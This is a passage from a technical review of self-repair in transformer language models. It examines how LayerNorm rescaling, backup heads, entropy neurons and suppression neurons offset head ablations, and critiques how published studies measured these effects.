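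This extreme case is unlikely in late layers. The scale ratio for L11H2 was above 1 on about 90 percent of the selected tokens, and the unclipped normalization terms were also noticeable when Rushing and Nanda measured them in logits. The early-layer results are more doubtful because early heads usually have small direct effects. Small normalization terms of either sign can then become large shares, and clipping keeps only the positive ones. The 30 percent average covers many layers, but the effect in logits stands out mainly in the later ones, so some of the early-layer figure may be an artefact of the method.

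Rushing and Nanda discuss the problem in an appendix. On many tokens the normalization term is larger than the head's direct effect, and clipping counts each of these tokens as 100 percent. They suggest that the 30 percent figure could partly mean that the normalization term exceeds the direct effect in 30 percent of cases, rather than that normalization offsets 30 percent of the direct effect in a typical case.

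Taken exactly, the alternative reading would require a share of zero or less on all the other tokens. In the example above, the normalization term exceeds the direct effect on one token in four, and the remaining 5 percentage points come from tokens B and C. In general, the clipped average sets an upper limit on how often the share reaches 100 percent. If it is 30 percent, then at most 30 percent of tokens can be at the cap. (Rushing and Nanda speak of the term being larger "in magnitude", which would also include large negative terms. Clipping sets those to zero, so the limit doesn't apply to them.)

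If normalization reliably offset 30 percent of each loss, a researcher could divide the measured loss by 0.7 to recover the head's direct effect, at least when no other component responded. No such correction would work if normalization offset everything on some tokens and almost nothing on others, which is probably closer to the truth given how noisy the individual tokens are.

Rushing and Nanda recommend treating the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. The abstract of their first version gave it as the amount of direct effect that normalization can repair. The published abstract still lists normalization as one of two mechanisms but omits the percentage.

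### Thirty percent of what?

The published paper also gives the 30 percent figure as a share of two different quantities. In the section that reports the measurement, normalization explains around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. In the introduction, normalization possibly explains 30 percent of the self-repair, and in the discussion it explains up to around 30 percent of the self-repair on average. Only the share of the direct effect matches the calculation.

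Normalization's share of the direct effect can differ from its share of self-repair because self-repair doesn't always restore the whole direct effect, which is one of the paper's main findings. If a head has a direct effect of 1, total self-repair of 0.6 and a normalization term of 0.3, normalization offsets 30 percent of the direct effect but supplies half of the self-repair. For heads in the last layer of a parallel model, normalization supplies all of the self-repair, whatever fraction of the direct effect that is. The 30 percent figure therefore doesn't imply that heads and MLP layers account for the other 70 percent of self-repair.

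Gupta and colleagues' results show how much the denominator can matter in practice. They zero-ablated several name-copying heads at once in six Pythia models and measured the difference between the logits of the two names. The amount removed was similar in every model. The shares below follow from the averages they report, without any clipping:

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Total self-repair | Normalization term | Share of direct effect | Share of self-repair |
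|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.864 | 0.120 | 15% | 14% |
| 1B | 0.795 | 1.021 | 0.045 | 6% | 4% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.783 | 0.028 | 4% | 4% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.412 | 0.065 | 7% | 16% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.268 | 0.009 | 1% | 3% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.270 | 0.049 | 6% | 18% |

In the 12-billion-parameter model, normalization offsets 6 percent of the removed direct effect but supplies 18 percent of the self-repair. The second share is larger because the other sources contribute so little self-repair in that model. In the three smallest models, where total self-repair roughly equals or exceeds the amount removed, the two shares are close.

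Gupta and colleagues removed progressively more heads from GPT-2 XL. With ten heads removed, total self-repair was 0.97 logits, of which about 0.14 was due to normalization. Normalization's contribution never exceeded 0.21 logits, and beyond about 140 heads it became slightly negative, adding to the damage.

All the Pythia shares of direct effect are well below 30 percent, but they don't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure, because the measurements differ in almost every way. The most important difference may be the choice of output. As the previous section explained, rescaling adds less to a small difference between two logits than to one large logit, and the two names' logits differed by only about 4 to 5 in these models.

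Applying the formula from the previous section to Gupta and colleagues' averages gives scale ratios of roughly 1.003 to 1.03, within the range that Rushing and Nanda measured for L11H2. The scale seems to have changed by a similar amount in the two studies, even though zero-ablating several heads at once might be expected to change it more than resampling one.

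## Experiments that hold normalization fixed or remove it

Rushing and Nanda ablated a head, froze the outputs of all later components and let only the normalization scale change. The logit recovered significantly compared with a run in which they also froze the scale, so rescaling alone can compensate for a lost head. Because the experiment froze every later component, it can't show whether those components would have responded without the rescaling.

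### Freezing every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues tested this while looking for backup heads, which do little in the intact model and take over when other heads are missing. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures the effect of ablating each head twice: once in the intact model, and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads. A head's score is the growth in its effect:

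growth = E(effect with the primary heads removed) − E(effect in the intact model)

E measures how much the ablation changes the logits across the vocabulary. It is the average over prompts of the variance in logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability under the intact model. A head that matters equally in both conditions has zero growth, however important it is, while a backup head has a high score.

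Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation on the indirect-object task. They zero-ablated the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads by growth. Eight of these 141 are the backup heads that Wang and colleagues had documented. The ranking's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 by chance. Conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.941, whereas ranking heads by their ablation effects in the intact model reached only 0.603.

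Rescaling could distort these scores. If removing the primary heads reduces the norm of the residual stream, the same output from another head moves the logits further. E is based on squared changes, so a scale ratio of 1.02 raises it by about 4 percent, even if the head's output is unchanged.

To rule this out, Gong and colleagues recorded the scales of all 25 LayerNorms (two per layer and the final one) in the intact run and reused them in every ablated run. Reusing the recorded values in an intact run reproduced the original logits to within 0.001, so the procedure itself introduced almost no error.

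| | Scales free to change | Scales frozen |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for finding the backup heads | 0.941 | 0.983 |
| Mean growth of the 8 backup heads | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| Mean growth of the other 133 heads | −0.001 | −0.030 |

Freezing the scales cut the number of wrongly ordered pairs from about 63 to 18 out of 1,064. When Gong and colleagues also froze the means that LayerNorm subtracts, the AUC was 0.978.

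With the layer normalization scales frozen, including those applied to their own inputs, the backup heads kept about 80 percent of their growth, so rescaling can't be the main cause of their response. The heads must be responding to a change in the residual stream's content, not just its length.

The other heads' mean growth fell by 0.029, about twice as much as the backup heads' did. The average head matters less once the primary heads are gone, which rescaling had masked. This is probably because some heads work by influencing the primary heads.

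Gong and colleagues also checked whether any disturbance of similar size would activate the backup heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the primary heads gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so the response depends on which heads are removed.

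The 80 percent figure refers to growth, which measures the size of a head's effect on all logits whether or not the head helps the correct answer, so it is not a share of self-repair. The experiment also froze all 25 LayerNorms together, so it can't isolate the effect of the final one. It does show that, in this circuit, rescaling adds background to the measurements but does not create the backup response.

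### Training GPT-2 to work without LayerNorm

A more drastic option is to remove the normalization. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced the standard deviation that LayerNorm computes for each token with a constant, the average over a few prompts, leaving only linear operations in LayerNorm. The constant is a reasonable approximation for most tokens because the standard deviation varies little except at the first position and at end-of-text markers.

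Replacing every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small at once damaged the model irreparably. Its cross-entropy loss (the average negative log probability of the correct next token, normally about 3 for this model) stayed far above 20 or became undefined. Replacing the LayerNorms gradually, with fine-tuning in between, let the model recover.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They first removed the LayerNorms before the MLP layers, then those before the attention layers, and then the final one. They added a training penalty that kept the length of the final residual stream similar across positions. For comparison, they fine-tuned copies of the models for the same number of steps without removing LayerNorm.

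The losses below are for text from The Pile, filtered to exclude sequences with tokens that never appear in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher in the models without LayerNorm than in the original models. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for some of this increase, including 0.07 of the 0.08 in GPT-2 large. Longer training did not close the remaining gap between the versions with and without LayerNorm.

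GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm, however, failed badly on a few sequences of unfiltered text from The Pile. Its extreme overconfidence on these sequences raised its average loss to 130, although its median loss was only slightly higher than the original model's (1.09 against 1.01).

The models without LayerNorm were overconfident in general. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the output distribution, a measure of the model's uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) suggests this may happen because the final normalization cancels any change in the residual stream's overall length, so training can't raise the model's confidence by lengthening the stream. Without that normalization, training on cross-entropy tends to keep pushing the logits up.

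### What the 49 percent gap measures

Baroni and colleagues compared a head's direct effect in GPT-2 small with the actual effect of subtracting its output from the final stream. The average gap was 49 percent, and there was no gap in the version without LayerNorm. In the copy fine-tuned with LayerNorm, the gap was 57.85 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 38.52 to 74.52 percent), so fine-tuning alone doesn't remove it.

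Baroni and colleagues treat the gap as an error in direct logit attribution. It is also the normalization term of self-repair under zero ablation with every later component frozen. If L is the fall in the correct token's logit after the subtraction, then Δlogit = −L and ΔDE = −DE, so

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE = DE − L

The percentage is the average size of DE − L divided by the average size of L.

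It is tempting to compare this with the share of around 30 percent that Rushing and Nanda reported, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and the scale ratio is 1.02 on each of two tokens:

| | Direct effect (DE) | Fall in the logit (L) | Normalization term (DE − L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Token B | −0.5 | −0.71 | 0.21 |

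Baroni and colleagues' method ignores the signs and gives (0.19 + 0.21)/(0.31 + 0.71), or 39 percent. Rushing and Nanda's method divides each normalization term by the direct effect, which gives 38 percent for token A and −42 percent for token B. It then sets the negative share to zero and averages the two shares to get 19 percent.

Rushing and Nanda would rarely include a token like B, because they kept only the 2 percent of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect. Baroni and colleagues included all tokens, and a given head has little effect on most of them. They also subtracted the head's output, which is equivalent to zero ablation with later components frozen, whereas Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation and let later components respond. The higher figure therefore doesn't imply that normalization compensates for more of the damage in GPT-2 small than in the models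 Rushing and Nanda studied.

Measuring self-repair in the models without LayerNorm would directly test how much of it remains when rescaling is impossible, but no published study appears to have done this.

Such a test would need the copies fine-tuned with LayerNorm as a control, because fine-tuning may change how later components respond. Even with this control, removing LayerNorm changes more than the final scale. In GPT-2 medium, the first token's stream normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that give at least 30 percent of their attention to the first token also falls, from 55 to 45 percent. A difference in self-repair could therefore come from changes in attention as well as from the missing rescaling.

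### Entropy neurons and the source of a scale change

Entropy neurons may change the final scale in response to an ablation, and the usual accounting would attribute that change to normalization.

Stolfo and colleagues explained how entropy neurons can have a large output but almost no direct effect. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in it have very little influence on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions, so they increase the stream's norm without favouring particular tokens.

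Baroni and colleagues confirmed that entropy neurons work through the normalization. They replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 medium with their averages. This increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

Entropy neurons can also respond to the removal of earlier heads. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100-token passages, each repeated once. During the repeat, induction heads (heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next) make the model very confident. An entropy neuron in the last layer, 11.2378, becomes more active and limits this confidence. When the researchers capped the neuron's activation at its average over the first copy, output entropy fell by up to 70 percent.

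They then disabled induction heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token. Disabling one head, L5H1, significantly reduced the neuron's activation. Disabling two more heads as well brought the activation close to its level before the repeat began.

Stolfo and colleagues did not measure self-repair, so the following account of it is an inference. When neuron 11.2378 becomes less active, it adds less length to the residual stream, so S' falls and the normalization amplifies the remaining logits. The neuron's direct effect is close to zero before and after this change, so its response barely appears in the total for the MLP layers and counts as normalization instead.

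The effect could be large. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an entropy neuron's output is 0.3 times as long as the final stream and perpendicular to everything else in it. Halving the neuron's activation reduces the squared length of the stream from 1 to 0.9325, which increases the normalization scale by a factor of about 1.036. A logit of 10 would rise by about 0.36, even though the neuron has no direct effect on it.

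This would be much like anti-erasure, in which a neuron that had been suppressing a confident prediction suppresses it less when the source of the confidence disappears. Unlike anti-erasure, it would act through the normalization scale and affect all tokens at once. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the normalization term arises this way.

A researcher could test whether later components affect the normalization scale after a head is ablated by calculating the change in scale in two ways. Subtracting the head's output from the recorded final residual stream, as Baroni and colleagues did, gives the change caused by removing that output alone. Running the model with the head ablated gives the total change, including the responses of later components. If the two differ, repeating the ablation with the entropy neurons held at their original activations would show how much they contribute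 to the difference.

The problem extends beyond GPT-2. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models from the Pythia, Phi, Gemma and Llama families, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models and their post-trained versions largely share the same ones. But the neurons' influence on the scale may differ between models. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that the entropy neurons it selected in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons, whereas those in GPT-2 have unusually large ones. All else being equal, neurons with smaller output weights would change the scale less.

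### When to freeze the scale

Freezing the normalization scale helps to find the components that respond to an ablation and to compare the contributions of individual heads. It is unsuitable for measuring how well the model performs without a head, because the scale would normally change when the head is removed.

Zero ablation needs freezing most, because it usually changes the scale most. The results of Gong and colleagues fit this explanation. With the scales free to change, conditional co-ablation did worst under zero ablation:

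| Replacement for a head's output | AUC for finding the backup heads |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.941 |
| Output from another prompt or position | 0.961 |
| Random values with the same mean and spread | 0.963 |
| Average output | 0.974 |

Freezing the scales under zero ablation raised the AUC to 0.983, higher than any of these. Rescaling may therefore explain much of zero ablation's disadvantage, although Gong and colleagues did not report results with frozen scales for the other replacements.

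Methods that estimate a component's importance from gradients, without removing it, have the same problem. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that the gradient includes the compensation from rescaling, so it underestimates the component's importance. To avoid this, they treat the normalization scale as a constant when computing gradients.

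The algebra from earlier shows how large the error can be. If a component's output has relative length a and cosine c with the stream, its gradient with respect to the logit, multiplied by its output, is

DE − a × c × logit

For a head with a direct effect of 0.5, a relative length of 0.2, a cosine of 0.3 and a correct-token logit of 10, the estimate is 0.5 − (0.2 × 0.3 × 10) = −0.1 if the scale is allowed to change. The head then appears to lower the correct-token logit, even though its direct effect is to raise it. With the scale held constant, the estimate is 0.5.

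Freezing normalization doesn't correct every error in gradient methods. Baroni and colleagues used gradients to predict the effect of replacing parts of GPT-2 small's residual stream with values from another prompt. The predictions were no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm, so other nonlinear steps probably cause most of that error.

The result also depends on which scales a researcher freezes. Freezing only the final scale doesn't affect any of the heads or MLP layers, because they come before it. This doesn't require another run, because multiplying the ablated logits by S'/S gives the frozen result, apart from the constants that come from LayerNorm's bias.

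Normalization gives each layer an input of fixed length, before the learned gain and bias are applied. Freezing the earlier scales lets that length change. If an ablation shortens the stream by 5 percent and the scale stays frozen, the next layer receives an input 5 percent shorter than any it received in training. The experiment therefore prevents one artificial effect of ablation but introduces another. Gong and colleagues' check on the intact model can't detect this, because the recorded scales are correct in that model.

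The choice of frozen value also matters. Reusing each token's own scale reproduces the intact model almost exactly, but when Heimersheim replaced every LayerNorm at once using average scales, the model broke irreparably.

Freezing the final scale also disables any response by entropy neurons. A frozen run can therefore make the model look less able to compensate than it is, at least in adjusting its confidence. Reporting both free and frozen results avoids having to choose, and the difference between their logits is exactly the normalization term.

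## Neuron-by-neuron measurements: small sets of neurons that stop opposing a removed head

Later heads and MLP layers still respond to an ablation when the final normalization is frozen. In Chinchilla 7B, late MLP layers lowered the predicted token's logit, an effect McGrath and colleagues called erasure. When they ablated an attention layer, part of the response came from these MLP layers lowering the logit less.

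They ablated every layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated early attention layers, most of the response came from other attention layers. The balance shifted toward MLP layers with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from them. At that layer, a straight-line fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the response. Rushing and Nanda found no relationship this regular when they removed single heads on ordinary text, perhaps because ordinary text mixes many kinds of prediction.

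### What counts as erasure

Rushing and Nanda call this effect anti-erasure and explain it with a simple example. An earlier component adds x to a token's logit, and a later one responds to the first component's output by adding −0.7x, so the pair contributes 0.3x. Zero-ablating the first component removes its x, but the later component no longer has that output to respond to and stops subtracting 0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In the self-repair formula, ΔDE is −x and Δlogit is −0.3x, so self-repair is 0.7x.

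Nothing in this example takes over the removed component's role. The intact model gained only 0.3x from the pair, and it loses the same 0.3x after the ablation. Ablation therefore measures the component's contribution correctly here, while the direct effect overstates it.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate this case from true backup. The output is y = x + f, where x normally has the value u and f is the response of a later component. With erasure, f = −x, so y is 0 before and after x is ablated (set to 0). With backup, f is 0 when x has its normal value and u when x is ablated, so y stays at u. Ablating x leaves the output unchanged in both cases, so a researcher has to look at what the later component does in the intact model to tell them apart.

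Erasure also requires a causal link between the two components. Suppose a third component, further upstream, causes a head to add x and a neuron to add −0.7x, but the neuron doesn't depend on the head. On ordinary text the two contributions would rise and fall together, just as in erasure. But removing the head would reduce the total by the full x, because the neuron would still subtract 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda exclude such cases from their definition of erasure.

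Opposition between layers is also common in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Most of the opposition came from MLP layers. To rule out a shared cause acting on both layers, the researchers scaled the earlier layer's output from zero to twice its normal size before the next layer read it. The opposition grew almost linearly with the scale, so the later layer was responding to the earlier one.

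This differs somewhat from the erasure that McGrath and colleagues described. Patrawala and colleagues measured the angle between whole vectors rather than effects on a token's logit, and the pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. They didn't find it in GPT-2, where Rushing and Nanda found anti-erasure near the output.

### One head and the neuron that responds most

An MLP layer's direct effect is the sum of its neurons' direct effects, apart from a constant from the layer's bias. Rushing and Nanda could therefore look for the neurons that produced a layer's response. They began with L10H11, a head in the second-to-last layer of Pythia-160M. Pythia runs the attention heads and MLP within each layer in parallel, so no other component comes between this head and the last MLP layer. Any neuron in that MLP that responds must be responding to the loss of the head's output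 or to the rescaling of the MLP's input.

The researchers resample-ablated the head on part of The Pile and kept the 2 percent of tokens on which the last MLP layer compensated most. On each of these tokens, they picked the neuron that compensated most and compared its direct effect before and after the ablation. On many tokens, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation.

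The MLP layer as a whole usually raised the correct token's logit, often by a lot, but it contained individual neurons that lowered it. Only a neuron-level measurement could reveal these neurons, whereas in Chinchilla 7B the erasure was visible in the totals for whole layers.

The arithmetic of a single neuron shows how this can happen. A neuron in GPT-2 or Pythia multiplies the normalized stream by its input weights, adds a bias and passes the sum through a function called GELU. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into something close to zero. Suppose the sum is 2.0, of which the head supplies 0.8, and each unit of activation lowers the correct token's logit by 0.2:

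| | Sum | Activation | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the head | 2.0 | 1.95 | −0.39 |
| Without the head | 1.2 | 1.06 | −0.21 |

The neuron has compensated for 0.18 logits. Only this part of its effect was erasing the head's contribution, since the remaining −0.21 has other causes. A negative direct effect therefore shows that a neuron was erasing a particular head only if the effect weakens when that head is removed.

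### Shares in four models

Rushing and Nanda then took one head with a large average direct effect from each of four models and measured every neuron in each model's last MLP layer.

| Model | Head removed | Layers from the head to the last layer | Neurons in the last MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L7H8 | 4 | 3,072 |
| GPT-2 small | L9H11 | 2 | 3,072 |
| Pythia-410M | L17H4 | 6 | 4,096 |
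| Llama-7B | L30H8 | 1 | 11,008 |

Unlike in the L10H11 experiment, other components come between these heads and the last MLP layer, so that layer's neurons may be responding to changes in those components as well as to the loss of the head.

For each head, the researchers used the 2 percent of tokens on which its direct effect was highest. On each token, they ranked the neurons by the share of that direct effect each one compensated for. For each of the top 50 ranks, they then counted how often the neuron at that rank compensated for at least 1, 2, 5, 10 or 50 percent.

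In Llama-7B, the top neuron repaired at least 10 percent of L30H8's direct effect on more than 40 percent of the tokens. The layer has 11,008 neurons, so each would have supplied about 0.009 percent if they had replaced the whole direct effect in equal portions. On the remaining tokens, more than half of the total, no neuron reached 10 percent.

Rushing and Nanda give no overall figure for the share of self-repair due to these neurons. They considered giving one but decided that small changes to the experiment could alter it too much. They report only anecdotally that a few top neurons together often accounted for the vast majority of the layer's self-repair.

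Other neurons in the layer also changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60 percent of the neurons barely changed, while the other 40 percent made mostly small changes that largely cancelled out. Measured by total absolute change, the response was uneven but hardly sparse. In Llama-7B, the neurons ranked from about 2,000 to 9,000 accounted for less than 15 percent of the total, so the other 4,000 or so changed at least ten times as much on average. In Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 neurons, about a quarter of the layer, accounted for roughly half of the total.

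In most of the four models, the top repairing neurons had negative direct effects before the ablation, as erasure requires. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron had a negative direct effect on average. The neurons ranked just below it must have compensated mostly by increasing their support for the correct token, which isn't anti-erasure. The evidence for anti-erasure is therefore not equally strong in all four models.

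The neurons that did the repair also varied from token to token. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens with the most self-repair for L10H11 in Pythia-160M and listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each. No neuron appeared on more than 16 percent of the lists, so no fixed set of neurons repairs this head. Some neurons clearly recur, since a given neuron would appear on only about 0.3 percent of random lists (10 out of 3,072). However, a neuron with unusually large output weights would recur on any list of large changes.

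### How sparse is the response?

When neurons' changes partly cancel, a few neurons can seem to explain almost any share of the net change. Suppose that, after an ablation, three neurons add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 logits, while a thousand others subtract 0.0003 each. The three add 0.6 and the thousand subtract 0.3, for a net gain of 0.3. The top three neurons then "explain" 200 percent of the layer's self-repair and 67 percent of the total absolute change, which is 0.9. If each of the thousand subtracted 0.0005 instead, the three neurons' share of self-repair would rise to 600 percent, even though their contributions were unchanged.

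Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that the top neurons' shares can add up to more than 1. This also weakens their informal observation that a few neurons often match most of the layer's total. Such a match could mean that the other neurons did nothing, or that thousands of them changed and their effects cancelled out.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, shows how much the denominator matters in intact models. Oskin counted how many components it takes to reach 90 percent of a prediction in a model of GPT-2 small's size, treating each MLP neuron and each channel of an attention head as a component. The ranking and the predictions were the same each time:

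| 90 percent of what? | Components needed (median) |
|---|---|
| Net contribution | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
| Absolute contributions | 23,971 |

The model has 46,080 such components, so the same prediction depends on about 0.1 percent of them or on half of them. Across 18 models, the contributions opposing the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution. If the net is 10 logits, the supporting contributions total about 80 and the opposing ones about 70. Shrinking all the opposing contributions by 1 percent would then restore 0.7 logits, as much as several large anti-erasure neurons. Shrinking the supporting contributions by the same amount would remove 0.8.

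When Oskin also removed 4, 16 or 64 of the strongest contributors at once, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their contributions. The remaining components must have made up part of the difference, but some of it may be rescaling, since Oskin measured raw logits. The result doesn't show whether the compensation came from a few neurons or from thousands.

Ranking creates a second problem, because the largest of several thousand random changes will look large by chance. If the changes in 11,008 neurons were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the largest would be about 3.9 standard deviations above zero on average, even with no self-repair.

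Noise of this simple kind probably can't explain the Llama-7B result. For the largest change to average 10 percent of the head's direct effect, the standard deviation of the neurons' changes would have to be about 2.6 percent of that effect. The layer's total would then typically rise or fall by about 2.7 times the head's direct effect, which is implausibly large for a response to the loss of one head.

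But neuron activations don't have to follow a bell curve. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports that neurons recurring across separately trained models are usually inactive and occasionally very active. In a layer with many such neurons, a few could change by a large amount, and so rank highest, after almost any disturbance.

That the top neurons started with negative effects isn't decisive either. A neuron that is strongly active on a token usually has many earlier components raising its activation, so removing any one of them tends to lower it. This weakens the neuron's effect on the correct token, whether it supports or opposes that token. If we then rank neurons by compensation, the opposing ones are at the top and look like erasers, while the supporting ones are at the bottom and look like breakage. The small, largely cancelling changes that Rushing and Nanda saw in 40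 percent of neurons are about what such a general weakening would produce.

The opposing neurons would still satisfy the causal definition of erasure, since they respond to the head. But they would be no more specialised in countering that head than in countering any other head.

Holding the top neurons at their original activations would not address the problem of how the neurons were selected. Only the final normalization comes after the last MLP layer, so at a fixed scale this control would just subtract the changes that the researchers had already counted. Two other controls would address the selection problem.

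The first is to rank the neurons using one replacement for the head's output and measure them using others, on the same token. Changes specific to one replacement would mostly disappear, while responses to the loss of the head would remain. Using the same token would also account for different neurons responding on different tokens.

The second is to disturb the stream by the same amount in an unrelated way, for example by replacing the output of a different head, one with a similar output norm but little direct effect on the token. If the top neuron still repaired 10 percent of L30H8's direct effect on 40 percent of tokens, the sparse response would be a general property of the layer. If the figure fell sharply, the sparse response would be a response to the loss of that head. Reporting the neurons that worsened the damage most alongside those that compensated most would also help.

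The published experiments include neither control. Oskin used a random-removal comparison, but for a different question. Removing the 128 strongest contributors changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 random components changed at most 5 percent of them.

### Suppression neurons

Choosing neurons before any ablation avoids the selection problem. Ahmad and colleagues criticize earlier work for ablating first and then sorting components by how much they changed. They used the model's weights to pick candidates for their own counterweights. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* had already used weights to define a class of neurons that looks much like Rushing and Nanda's erasers.

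Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix shows how strongly the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a small set of related tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. One such neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. The distribution of a suppression neuron's effects has heavy tails (high kurtosis) and negative skew. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a small set of related tokens instead, so their effects have heavy tails and positive skew.

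In five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, but in the last layers the balance shifted abruptly to suppression neurons. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, also found suppression neurons concentrated near the output in the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models they studied. They tentatively suggest that these layers sharpen the prediction by removing features that are no longer useful.

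Rushing and Nanda measured neurons only in the last MLP layer, where suppression neurons are most common. Anti-erasure may therefore be less important in earlier MLP layers.

Suppression neurons also behave as erasers should. They are active far more often when the next token is one they suppress, so a neuron that suppresses years tends to be active just before a year. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues think that such a neuron responds when a year is plausible but not certain. Many prediction and suppression neurons act on the same set of tokens, and the researchers suggest that together they produce a better-calibrated estimate than any one neuron could. If so, removing a head that promotes a year would make a year look less likely, and the suppression neurons would become less active. This would be anti-erasure, and the researchers suggest a link with self-repair.

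The link would also explain why the top repairing neurons vary, because a neuron that suppresses years can't compensate when the correct token is a parenthesis. Rushing and Nanda noticed that the same neurons often compensated within a prompt but not across prompts, and mention suppression neurons as a possible reason.

They did not test whether the neurons are the same, though the test would be fairly simple. On each token, a researcher could check whether the top repairing neurons meet the weight-based definition and whether the correct token is in the set they suppress. The comparison group should be equally active neurons in the same layer that also have a negative direct effect on the token. The top repairers tend to have negative effects anyway, so without this control, that tendency alone would explain part of the result.

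Oskin looked for another kind of specialised suppression but didn't find it. The experiment compared pairs of positions that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions, so each winning token had a plausible rival. In at least 95 percent of pairs, the losing token still had a positive net contribution, but the winner's was larger. Removing eight of the winner's strongest supporters changed the prediction in 30 to 72 percent of pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight of the loser's strongest suppressors made the loser win in only 8 to 26 percent of pairs, and Oskin reports that the same removal would have worked as well for any other token.

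This is evidence against small sets of neurons that suppress a particular rival token. But erasure acts on the token the model is already promoting, and Oskin's experiment didn't test for neurons that respond to that token. Oskin also excluded Pythia and similar models because the method assumes sequential layers, while two of Rushing and Nanda's four models were from the Pythia family.

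## Graded interventions and unablated models: whether the opposition exists beforehand

Rushing and Nanda's anti-erasure neurons opposed a head while it was present and opposed the answer less once it was removed. But their experiment compared only these two states, so it couldn't show how the opposition changed between them. A neuron's opposition might weaken in proportion to the signal it receives, as it would on ordinary text whenever that signal was weaker. Or it might stay the same until the signal is lost, which would look much more like a repair mechanism.

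Intermediate states can help tell these apart. Ahmad and colleagues created them by turning a signal down in steps and then reversing it.

### A signal that can be turned down

They gave each model a factual statement and asked whether it was true or false. For each of 1,208 true statements, they made a false partner by replacing one detail with another of the same type, such as a different city. The verdict margin is the average logit of the correct answer's spellings ("True", "true" and so on) minus the average logit of the wrong answer's spellings. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs.

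In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, carry much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin by 53 to 57 percent. Such a swap both removes the right signal and inserts the wrong one, so swapping every activation in the model would reduce the margin by 200 percent, leaving an equally large margin for the wrong answer. By that measure, the core carries a little over a quarter of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues describe it as carrying more than half because they don't divide the reduction by 200 percent.

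The dose, λ, sets how much of the signal remains. If a is a core neuron's activation on the current statement and m is the midpoint between its activations on the two partners, then

activation at dose λ = m + λ(a − m)

At +1 the neuron is intact, at 0 its activation no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones, and at −1 it has the activation of the opposite statement. The researchers also tried −3, −5 and −7, which exaggerate the wrong signal.

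Standard ablations also give doses on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose the dose. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Zero ablation then gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal, and +2 on the false one, which doubles it. Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 on pairs whose two activations were close together. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives doses near +1 or −1, depending on which kind of statement is drawn.

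They suggest that some of the noise in earlier self-repair studies is variation in dose. This is plausible, but they didn't reanalyse the earlier data. Rushing and Nanda also took replacement activations from unrelated text, which has no matched opposite to define the scale.

### Straight lines and switches

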